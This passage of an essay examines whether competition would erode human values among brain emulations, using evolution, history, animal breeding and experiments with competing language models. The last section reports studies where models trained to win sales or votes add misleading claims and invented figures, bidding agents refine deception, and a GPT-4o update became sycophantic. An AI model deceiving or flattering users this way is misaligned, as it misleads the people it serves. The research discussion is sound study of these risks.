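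We may also admire workaholics because we benefit from their work without having to live with them. *The Economics of Workaholism* treats overwork as a possible addiction that is more likely among people with high incomes and can harm their colleagues and families.

Another disagreement concerns how much a life at subsistence is worth. Hanson points out in his book that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived at about subsistence. Caplan replied that hearing this would not make any middle-class parent feel better about their own child living that way. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that he was only asking readers to keep it in mind, and that making them like the em era was not his job. He has argued elsewhere that people who think such lives are not worth living must think the same of most of their ancestors. But someone can consistently be glad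 that our ancestors lived and still prefer a future with fewer people and better lives.

Hanson has said that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway sounds good to him. Suppose, in invented units, that each of 8 billion people today has a life worth 100, and that each of 8 trillion ems has a life worth 1. The ems' lives are then worth ten times as much in total. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite Parfit's point that it is hard to imagine one life millions of times better than ours, but easy to imagine millions of times as many lives. For someone who adds up welfare in this way, the crucial question is which mood is most productive. If that mood is slightly worse than nothing, so that each em's life is worth −1, the 8 trillion ems add a loss as large as the gain would have been.

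Others think that workers' contentment can't settle the matter, however many workers there are. Bostrom notes that the em economy might be deeply objectionable even if every worker were constantly pleased with it. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AIs had moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. This objection seems to apply to an em whose employer has edited out its wish for free evenings. It applies less clearly to a copy of someone who never wanted them, although both ems might do the same work with equal enthusiasm.

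Hanson advises readers who dislike the em world to look at it first as a typical resident would, and to listen to that resident's criticisms of our own time. Alexander answers that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are his and he would do almost anything to defend them. Two copies of the same person could have this disagreement. An em clan could load the original save, who likes to spend evenings with friends, and introduce it to a descendant who no longer wants to and is delighted with the change. Each would feel sorry for the other and would report its feelings accurately.

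## Evidence from evolution, human history and animal breeding

Nobody can observe an em economy to find out whether kindness or play would be an advantage there. But living things have competed for scarce resources for billions of years, most people who ever lived were poor, and animal breeders have recorded how behaviour changes when they select for output. These cases can show how real creatures respond to pressure, though none involves copied minds.

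### Kindness as a product of competition

In a keynote talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether competition destroys human values. Alexander and others fear that Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until its members can barely support themselves, would wear away love, friendship and fairness. Millidge replied that our ancestors acquired these traits under that kind of competition, so something must be wrong with a model in which it only removes what we value.

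His explanation is that a group whose members work together beats the same number of people fighting each other, so selection favours whatever holds a group together. Affection gives an animal friends who help when it is in trouble. Anger makes it punish cheats, and envy discourages anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Many mammals have versions of these drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar. Ideas such as duty and charity came later, as people worked out which rules kept cooperation going and taught them to their children.

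Millidge is also sceptical of slack, the freedom to behave in ways that are not the most competitive. Alexander thinks slack is what protects our values, but Millidge thinks populations with slack mostly drift at random and usually end up somewhere strange rather than good.

He uses plankton to argue that competition need not leave only one kind of winner. A great many species of plankton live in a nearly uniform ocean, even though they compete for the same sunlight. One reason is what biologists call frequency-dependent selection. When a species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and its advantage shrinks. This is a good reason to expect an em economy to have many clans in many trades, but it is little evidence about whether any of them would have hobbies, because species can differ enormously without any of them having leisure.

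An online commenter objected to Millidge that evolution could have made tool-using social omnivores whose instincts were as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. That weakens the case for expecting human-like values in AIs, but ems would start with our instincts.

Another commenter distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating for one's own benefit. Somebody who cooperates for their own benefit will readily stop when the benefit ends. Human friendship is harder to abandon because it is part of our evolved psychology. Ems would inherit real friendship, which gives them a head start over a machine that has to calculate whether to behave well. But an em who only calculated would behave like a loyal one most of the time and would be cheaper to employ the rest of the time. If clans could find or make such ems, competition might replace friendship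 with a good imitation of it.

### Millidge's conditions, applied to emulations

Millidge doesn't expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere, and he lists six conditions for them: the agents have roughly equal power, they can gain from dealing with each other, they can cheat and so have to police cheating, they remember past dealings, they communicate well, and they lack the computing power to work out the best move every time. He asks whether AIs would meet these conditions, but the same question applies to ems.

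Clans would be fairly equal at first. If the best clan in a trade is only about 3% more productive than the next, as Hanson estimates, it could not bully all the others at once. Millidge points out that being stronger than any one rival is far from being stronger than all of them together, so weaker clans can form coalitions against the strongest. But copying, which makes cooperation within a clan easier, might also make it easier for one clan to outgrow the rest. Empires stopped growing partly because a ruler had to send generals to conquer new territory, and a general might try to take the throne. A ruler who could send a copy of himself would have less to worry about, especially if his copies were as loyal as Shulman thinks they could be.

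A clan of lawyers would gain much more from trading with a clan of surgeons than with another clan of lawyers, because lawyers and surgeons each need what the other sells. In an economy at subsistence, a computer running one clan's members also isn't available to run a rival clan's. Kindness towards customers and suppliers is therefore more likely to survive than kindness towards rivals.

Cheating would remain possible between clans, but less so within them. Millidge suspects that much of human morality exists to deter cheats and would lose its purpose if AIs could read each other's minds. A clan comes close to reading its members' minds when it tests saved copies of them. It would be much more reluctant to let another clan test those copies, since anyone who can run a copy of an em can also steal it, and Hanson expects ems to fear mind theft more than the end of any one copy. Ems would therefore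 still need to judge the character of outsiders and get angry with the dishonest ones.

Spurs cause the most trouble for cooperation that depends on remembering who cheated. Suppose two ems each gain $3 from an honest deal and $1 if they both cheat, while a cheat who meets an honest partner takes $5 and leaves the partner with nothing. If a victim never trusts the cheat again, honesty pays only when there is at least a 50% chance, after each deal, that the two will deal again. A spur that will end within the hour has almost no chance of meeting the same partner again, so it would do better to cheat.

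Clans can repair this if victims hold the whole clan responsible, because some copy from the cheat's clan will almost certainly deal with the victim's clan again. A customer who catches one copy cheating also learns about the others, since they share the same character. Hanson expects the law to make clans liable for what their members do, and expects clans to police their members to protect their reputations. However, this system depends on written records, because if both parties to a deal were spurs, neither remembers it the next day. Accounts and lawsuits would serve much of the purpose that gratitude and grudges serve for us, so those feelings might be less useful.

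Ems could communicate at least as well as we do. Because they have human brains, their computing limits would be like ours, but they could get around those limits. We follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because we can't work out the consequences in every case. A clan deciding whether to break a large contract could give one copy a full year of its own time to work them out. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson thinks is typical, the answer would arrive in under nine hours. The clan would have to pay for a year of running, so it would do this only when a lot was at stake, and honest habits would last longest in small dealings.

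The conditions look much worse between an em and a biological human. If the human takes a minute to reply, the wait feels like nearly 17 hours to an em running a thousand times faster. The human's labour is worth almost nothing to the em, so the em gains from the relationship only while the human owns something it needs. The two are also far from equal in power. One commenter asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and said that our treatment of other beings on the planet is not encouraging. A reply, apparently by Millidge, had already granted that competition only sometimes produces goodness, and that the cooperation it favours doesn't have to include humans.

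His argument is therefore fairly good evidence that ems would go on making friends and keeping promises among themselves, but it gives biological humans very little reason to feel safe.

### Life near subsistence

Human history offers a more direct test of whether poverty destroys what we value. For thousands of years before industry, most people lived close to subsistence, and they still fell in love, sang, prayed and held festivals. Low income by itself therefore doesn't remove these things, but it may reduce them. Hanson reports that farmers spent less time on music and art than the foragers before them, and did harder, more tedious work. These societies also had slavery and war, so if we use them as evidence that human psychology survives poverty, we also have to accept that it permits slavery and war.

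Selection would work much faster on poor ems than it did on poor farmers. Ten thousand years of farming is about 400 human generations. If employers chose every day which ems to run, ems would go through as many rounds of copying in 13 months. A landlord with an unproductive tenant could look for a better one, but he couldn't fill every farm with copies of the best farmer in the country. Villagers who lost a little output by singing at harvest time were therefore in much less danger than ems who lost as much would be.

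Farming villages also needed love for a reason that copying would remove. Raising the next generation of workers took years of care from willing adults, whereas an em clan would load its next generation from a file. History shows that affection survives among poor people who still need parents. No society has ever had workers who didn't need parents, so we don't know what would happen to affection in one.

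### Foragers, farmers and the effect of wealth

Hanson thinks that poverty changes what people care about, and that this has already happened once. In his account, foragers lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50 people, shared the meat of large animals, and had strict norms against bragging and giving orders. Farming required behaviour that felt wrong to them, such as staying in one place, defending property, accepting class differences and fighting in wars. Strong pressure to conform and religions whose gods cared about morality got them to behave this way.

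Industry then made people rich enough to worry less about what would happen if they broke the rules. They drifted back towards forager attitudes, with more leisure, more equality and more relaxed views about sex. The big exception is work, where schools train us to accept more ranking and more detailed orders than most farmers would have put up with, because otherwise we couldn't earn industrial incomes. Hanson regards our era as a "dreamtime" in which wealth protects us from the consequences of our mistakes, an idea related to his present worry about cultural drift. Ems would be poor again, so he expects many of the farmers' values to return.

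In his review on Econlib, Caplan objected that human nature is largely constant. He finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as those in modern fiction, and the historians of ancient Rome make at least as much sense to him as modern ones. This is good evidence that basic emotions have stayed the same, although the old books we still read are probably the ones whose characters make the most sense to us. It is weaker evidence about how people live, since we can understand a Roman's grief or ambition and still be appalled that he owned slaves. Hanson's theory requires only conduct and attitudes to change, and these can change a lot while basic emotions stay the same.

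Caplan also said that income has almost no correlation with conservatism. He said rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson answered that he had just cited studies showing strong correlations between nations' wealth and culture, and had explained in some detail which kind of conservatism he meant. Caplan replied, also on Econlib, that most readers use the word differently and would be confused.

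Hanson and Caplan disagree less than this suggests. Most of what Hanson predicts for ems concerns religion, marriage, hierarchy and duty, and by Caplan's own summary, richer societies are more liberal on most such questions. Caplan has a point about work and trade. Hanson expects ems to value hard work more because they are poor, but if Caplan is right, poverty also tends to make people less keen on free markets. That could matter in an economy whose workers would gain a lot from restricting competition.

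Four decades of survey data give Hanson partial support. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout. But values about tolerance and self-expression moved further apart, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and neighbouring countries came to resemble each other more. Many poorer countries grew much richer in those years, so if wealth alone determined values, we would expect their values to have moved closer to the West's.

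None of this evidence tests the step that matters most for ems, a lasting fall in income. People who have been poor for generations learned their values from poor parents, whereas the first ems would be adults who remembered growing up in a rich world. Hanson may be right that they would come to value duty and hierarchy, but they might just as easily become resentful.

### Foxes bred for tameness

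Human populations change slowly and for many reasons at once. Breeding experiments show the effects of fast, deliberate selection, and in the most famous one the breeders selected for temperament alone.

The Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms, and selected those that showed the least fear when somebody put a hand into the cage. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the original foxes were frightened or aggressive, and the experimenters bred from about the tamest 10% of each generation. Within about ten generations, they had foxes that sought out human company. *Being a Dog* reports that the tame foxes also had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

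Popular accounts also say that breeding animals for tameness alone produced floppy ears, curly tails, white patches and other features of domestic animals. If that were true, an employer who selected ems only for docility might unintentionally change many unrelated human traits.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, argue that most of this story is wrong. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that breeders on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had kept since the late 1800s. The island's foxes were already unusually friendly, as in a 1922 photograph of a breeder holding one in his arms, and some had white patches or floppy ears.

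Lord and colleagues also checked how common the extra traits were in Belyaev's population. About 12% of the selected foxes had white patches, compared with 1% of unselected ones, and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1%. Ears that were slow to stand up were about equally rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. They found no evidence that the tamer foxes within the selected group were more likely to have any of these traits. In a small breeding population, differences as large as those in coats and tails can arise by chance.

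Other researchers defended the idea that domesticated animals share a set of traits. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome (2020)* argues that Lord and colleagues' criteria were too strict and that a small core of shared traits is real, but agrees that there is little evidence that a single genetic change produces them all. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises Zeder's argument that if the founding foxes already had the traits of domestic animals, that can't show that domestic animals lack a shared set of traits.

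The dispute does not undermine the finding that the foxes' temperament changed, and Caplan's argument relies on that finding. He expects employers to fill the economy with docile ems, and the fox experiment suggests that docility responds quickly to selection when some of the starting animals already have it. The top 10% on a normally distributed trait average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and copies, unlike fox cubs, would keep that whole advantage. When Belyaev tried the same approach with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up. Employers would not need to breed ems, but they would still need suitable people who had agreed to be scanned.

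Belyaev's fox experiment doesn't show whether docility can coexist with high output in a demanding job, because he fed his tamest foxes regardless of their other abilities.

### Hens chosen by the cage

Employers would mostly choose ems for their output, so laying hens are a better comparison. Farmers often keep several hens in one cage, where the hens peck and sometimes eat each other. Many farms trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage.

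In 1982, the geneticist William Muir started an experiment with White Leghorns. He put all the daughters of one father in a cage together, and then kept or rejected the whole family according to how it did as a group. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports these results for birds whose beaks nobody had trimmed:

| Measure, over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
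|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, selected hens in crowded cages were no more likely to die than unselected hens living alone, of which 9.1% died. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation. Egg production rose mainly because the hens lived twice as long, although the surviving birds also laid about 30% more often.

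Selecting the best individual layers can do the opposite. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes a commercial strain whose egg production rose significantly over more than 20 years of selection, while deaths from aggression among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) state in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that individual selection from the same starting flock as the 1982 experiment worsened survival. The abstracts of the 1996 reports mention only an unselected control and a commercial strain as comparisons, so the opposite results may partly reflect different ancestry.

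The explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a bullying hen lays 10 more eggs a year because she gets more food, but costs each of her 11 cage mates 2 eggs. A breeder who looks at individual records sees a hen who is 10 eggs better than average and breeds from her. Her cage has actually lost 12 eggs, and if all 12 hens inherit her temper, each of them gains 10 and loses 22. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, write this as

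total breeding value = direct effect + (*n* − 1) × social effect,

where *n* is the number of animals in the cage and the social effect is what one animal's genes do to each of the others. Selecting individuals backfires when the genes that help an animal do enough harm to its neighbours. It is the same danger as in the Price equation, where whatever goes along with being copied will spread.

Muir and his co-authors later tested the idea on quail, which also fight and eat each other. They bred two populations for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method for both and changing only which birds lived together. In one population, the 16 birds in each cage were half-siblings or closer. In the other, the cages were mixed, so that no two birds had the same father. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the cages of relatives and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. In the later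 rounds, 6.6% of the birds caged with relatives died, compared with 8.5% of those in mixed cages. Muir and colleagues calculated that, among relatives, placing even about 20% of the emphasis in selection on the group's performance would achieve nearly all that pure group selection could.

For a team of copies of one em, the danger almost disappears. Ellen and colleagues show that when the members of a group are clones, choosing individuals by their own performance always moves the population in the intended direction. A copied bully has to work with other bullies, and their output will be poor. Hanson expects firms to go further and copy whole teams that have worked well together, which is close to what Muir did with his cages. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* recommends the same remedy for human institutions, pointing to sports teams and professional organisations that already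 judge groups as well as individuals. Employers who want productive ems would have good reason to choose ones who are pleasant to work with.

It is less clear that such ems would be pleasant to anyone else. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared the behaviour of Muir's birds, after seven generations, with the unselected control and a commercial strain. In cages of 12, Muir's hens fought least and the commercial hens fought most. But in paired contests, Muir's hens were no gentler than the control hens, and the males from his line were more aggressive than the control males and tended to dominate them. Selection had made the hens better at living in that kind of cage without making the whole line gentle.

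Muir also owned every cage, so if one family of hens had been able to harm the family in the next cage, he would have lost eggs and had a reason to breed against that behavior. In a market, competing teams usually belong to different firms. If an em team did well by cheating its competitors' customers, or by taking property from humans who couldn't defend it, its owner would see it as worth copying.

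## Experiments with language models that compete

Nobody can run a trial like Muir's hen breeding on ems, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a rough substitute. They pick up a wide range of human behaviour from the enormous body of human text they learn from, as Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli note in *The Energy Society* (2026). Anyone who has a model's file can copy it exactly. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue that models in everyday use meet the conditions for evolution, because they vary, later versions take over strategies from earlier ones, and users and companies favour the versions that do the job best.

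### How a language model differs from an em

An em starts as one particular person, whereas a language model has learned from a vast number of writers. It can imitate a saint or a swindler, so a single sentence of instructions can change its behaviour a great deal. Developers can also reshape it easily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this with the models behind ChatGPT. Staff train a model on examples of ideal answers, then have it write its own, score them on several measures, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If ems are as hard to tweak as Hanson expects, language models should lose human traits under pressure faster than ems would.

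An em would have its own reasons to compete, since it would need its wages to keep running, whereas a language model's earnings go to whoever operates it. Developers also train language models to be helpful and honest, and the person an em was copied from would not have had this training. When a model cooperates, we can't easily tell whether it learned this from human writing or from its developer.

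### Learning what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes and attention. For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote competing sales pitches from the same description. Twenty simulated shoppers, all played by another language model, each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that the majority chose and the reasoning it had written before that pitch. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments. They did the same with campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles.

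They then tested each trained model against its original on new material, and used a more capable model to look for harmful content. These are some of the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against the original | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
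| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Real people, like the simulated shoppers, tended to prefer the trained Llama's sales pitches. El and Zou showed them pairs of pitches by the original and trained versions, and participants preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%.

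Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, which covered two models and five kinds of harm. The increases look larger as percentages than as counts. Qwen's invented figures on social media rose by 189%, which is about 32 more posts in every 1,024. Llama's misleading sales claims rose by 14%, or about three more pitches. The paper's abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misleading claims by 5.7%.

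Every prompt, before and after training, included an instruction to stay true to the description, the biography or the facts. Deception still rose, but El and Zou didn't train any model without the instruction, so we don't know how much deception it prevented.

A repeat of the experiment used shoppers and voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misleading sales claims rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but the rate of invented figures in speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 6%. The models learned different behaviour depending on what their particular audience liked.

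The bad habits were ones that plenty of human salespeople have. When selling a watch case, the original model did not mention the material. One trained version praised its "high-quality materials", and the other said it was silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The training made the model more like those salespeople, and selective copying would do roughly the same to a population of ems. The training also rewarded claims that the shoppers couldn't check. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish some invented claims because they have other sources of information.

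In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents bid for a contract. Each had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and weaknesses. A third model, GPT-4o, read only what the bidders said and chose the winner, while another copy of GPT-4o compared their claims with the profiles. Afterwards, an agent could study the contest and rewrite its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after one revision, and it made more false claims.

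Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that honest bidders could not displace it, but one revision is too few to show that. Before any revision, the six models already made at least one false claim 84% to 94% of the time in single-proposal contests with no mention of deception. The experiment is therefore better evidence that competition refines deception than that competition creates it.

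### When users choose the flatterer

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, is a real case of selection by approval. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said the update added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

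Users' approval mattered again when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, and the standard test results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update based on the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, its staff could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

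OpenAI said the release was the wrong call. Its staff could undo it because they had kept the old version, as an em's owner could keep an earlier copy, and because they cared about something other than the ratings. If a rival had been winning customers with a flattering model, OpenAI might have found this harder, and we can't tell from a single case whether it would still have undone the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should be a better measure, but it is still a measure of what users like.

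### Cooperation passed down the generations

Vallinder and Hughes studied how cooperation changes when successful agents pass on their strategies. Twelve copies of one model played a game in which a donor gives up part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The donor sees how the recipient treated its last partner. After twelve rounds, the richest six stayed, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

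Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and groups of GPT-4o became less generous. Claude's success depended on the first generation, which gave away at least 50% of its resources on average in the three runs that went well, and 44% and 47% in the other two. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so some of the improvement may have come from how Claude rewrites advice and not from selection. The Price equation also separates these two effects.

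In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents played a repeated game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They cooperated more when their group also had to compete against other groups. Most of the increase was within groups, as with Muir's hens, and its size depended on the model. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents shared a lake and had to catch enough to live on without using up the fish. With smaller models, groups that began with selfish beliefs often survived longer than altruistic ones, which sometimes caught too little and starved.

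*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that competition can preserve cooperation. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which were turned into programs that played each other for 1,000 rounds at a time. The payoffs matched those in the earlier example of two ems making a deal, with points in place of dollars. The population began with twelve agents, four with each attitude, and copies of the higher scorers gradually replaced the others until only one attitude remained.

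Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. In the other two, neutral strategies won slightly more often, and they also cooperated with each other nearly all the time. Aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They did badly because their opponents stopped cooperating with them.

Cooperation did much worse when more agents started out aggressive. With eight of the twelve aggressive at the start, aggression would have won 67% of the time by chance. It won 12% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plainest prompt, but 65% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash with another prompt. Agents that retaliate against cheating can't tell an accidental cheat from a deliberate one, and when each move also had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time, so selection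 no longer helped cooperators much.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much gloomier results in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write strategies for users who wanted their assistant either to serve the group or to look after itself. In each generation, 512 simulated users played shared-resource games and tended to copy the setup of anyone who had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Its last two columns give the group's earnings on a scale from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

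| Game | Users serving the group, groups of 4 | Users serving the group, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some consisted entirely of cooperators and earned enough to be worth copying. Muir's cages worked for the same reason. A group of 64 nearly always includes some members who take advantage of the rest.

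Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why the two studies disagree, but the difference between their games may be the reason. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, each agent faced one opponent for 1,000 rounds and could punish it for cheating. The agents in the larger games knew only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they could not single out the cheats. This fits Millidge's view that cooperation depends on remembering past dealings. Being able to single out cheats also matters more than which model is playing. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, yet its selfish strategies made up 65% and 80% of the population in two of the games with groups of 64. Likewise, two clans of ems that trade every day could keep each other honest, but a clan that shares a power grid with hundreds of others might not limit its use for their sake.

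### Paying to keep running

In most of these experiments, an agent that does badly only loses points. An em that earned too little would stop running. Hansen and colleagues came closer to this by making agents use energy to think. Five small models started with a stock of energy and used some for every token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes. They could gain more by answering exam questions, and a model that ran out stopped until another gave it some.

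The instructions differed in one sentence, which told each agent to maximize either its own energy or everyone's. Agents working for the group gave energy to revive others, and some of them ran out as a result. Shulman expected a clan to need careful selection and testing to get that kind of sacrifice, but here one sentence of instruction was enough. Agents working for themselves rarely chose sabotage, even when it took little energy, but they sometimes gave the others self-serving advice. The three smallest models also kept running for all 30 simulated days in every competitive run, while the larger ones used more energy than they earned. Nothing passed from one run to the next, but a market that copied the survivors would have ended up with the minds that needed less energy, as Bostrom feared.

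In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) had sixteen copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gather food on a grid and varied how much each copy had to consume per turn. They made 11 or 12 trades when they had to consume 2 units, 29 at 5 units, and 8 at 7 units, where most of them died too quickly to trade. This suggests that agents trade most under moderate hardship. But Pasichnyk ran nearly every setting only once, so the peak could be due to chance.

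The experiment most like an em economy comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their written instructions, answered a hard arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

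When mistakes were expensive, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When only tokens were expensive, it fell from 37% to 10%, even though nobody had penalized accuracy. Agents that wrote less were cheaper to run but more often wrong, because the model needs to write out the steps of a sum. Across all agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. By the end, the surviving instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents did not know how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, so they were not adapting strategically.

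Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. If anything, rewording alone made the instructions more thorough, so in the market that charged for tokens, selection had overcome a drift toward thoroughness. The equivalent for ems would be an employer who pays for each finished case and never checks the work, and care would disappear from that workforce without anyone objecting to it.

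This result depended on what the experimenters chose to reward. In a real market, customers would notice wrong sums and stop paying for them, but some work is harder to check. To predict which human traits would survive among ems, we would need to know what their customers can check, and we can't learn that from a simulated market.

The agents' pay was also artificial. It stayed at 100 units however many agents could do the job, and the population stayed at twenty, so nothing pushed wages towards subsistence. The agents paying for tokens didn't reach a steady state. At the start, the average agent spent 309 tokens to earn 100 units, and at that rate it would go bankrupt in its fifth round. By the end, it spent 160 and was still losing 60 units a round. The service was ruined within the twenty-five rounds, but the experiment was too short to show what kind of agent could make a living.

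Willis and colleagues ran their simulation for 2,000 generations, but its users could choose among only three models and two attitudes, with strategies written in advance. Pilgrim and colleagues allowed new variants in every round, but ran only 25 rounds. In the earlier example, a tolerance for life as a spur that began in one in a million minds took 145 rounds to spread. A trait that rare could not appear among twenty agents unless someone happened to write it into their instructions.

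## Whether minds that foresee the loss could prevent it

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market did not know how it paid them, so they could not object as their accuracy fell. Ems would know how their market paid them. The first ems would remember reading forecasts like Hanson's, and any em could work out how fast a trait spreads. A rare trait goes unnoticed for most of the time it takes to become common, so anyone who waited for the change to become obvious would act late. Someone who expected the change could act at once, while people who want free evenings still owned nearly everything.

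An em could try to outlast her rivals alone, by working as hard as they do and enjoying herself later. Or ems could act together to change the rules of the competition.

### Workers, owners and what they want

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete in the long run. He considers it settled that once technology is mature, machines will outcompete biological humans at almost any kind of work, and that a future that depended on human labour would need massive limits on competition. But people who no longer work can still get what they want if somebody else works on their behalf. Carlsmith separates the labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard supplies the labour and your care for the children directs it. If you replaced the guard with a machine,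 the children would be just as safe.

A contract lawyer who works so that she can have free evenings supplies the labour, holds the values and enjoys the evenings herself. If her employer finds cheaper labour, she loses the evenings along with the work. She could protect them by owning a firm whose workers never want an evening off, because its profits could pay for hers. The biological shareholders in Hanson's forecast would be in much the same position as that owner.

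It then matters whether an owner who wants free evenings can keep her wealth when competing with owners who want only more wealth. Carlsmith leaves out of his argument the resources needed to get workers to pursue their owner's aims, which Shulman's clans would spend on tests and resets. Even if this took no resources, he thinks some values could be a handicap because of their content.

### Races that nobody wants

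Sometimes competition leaves every competitor worse off, whatever they value. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who spread from star to star. Each colony lands at an "oasis", grows there for a time, and spends what it has built up on launching seeds towards other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it, and many seeds fail on the way. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that each colony founds at the edge of the settled region is

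G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources it has gathered by the time of launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive.

If G is 2, colonists can leave earlier with fewer resources, or aim farther and lose more seeds, and those who do will pull ahead. Soon only they remain at the front, and the process repeats until G falls to 1. From then on, a colony at the front puts everything it has into seeds, of which one survives on average. Competition has used up the whole surplus, much as it does when ems bid their wages down to the cost of running them.

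These colonists would give up a lot for a small advantage. If seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that face half the risk. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Even colonists who fell behind the front would hurry to catch up rather than stay to build a lasting civilization, if they kept their ancestors' preferences. The model assumes that colonists' values vary enough, and that the race lasts long enough, for selection to decide who is in front. It does not cover coordination between colonies, which Hanson leaves to later work.

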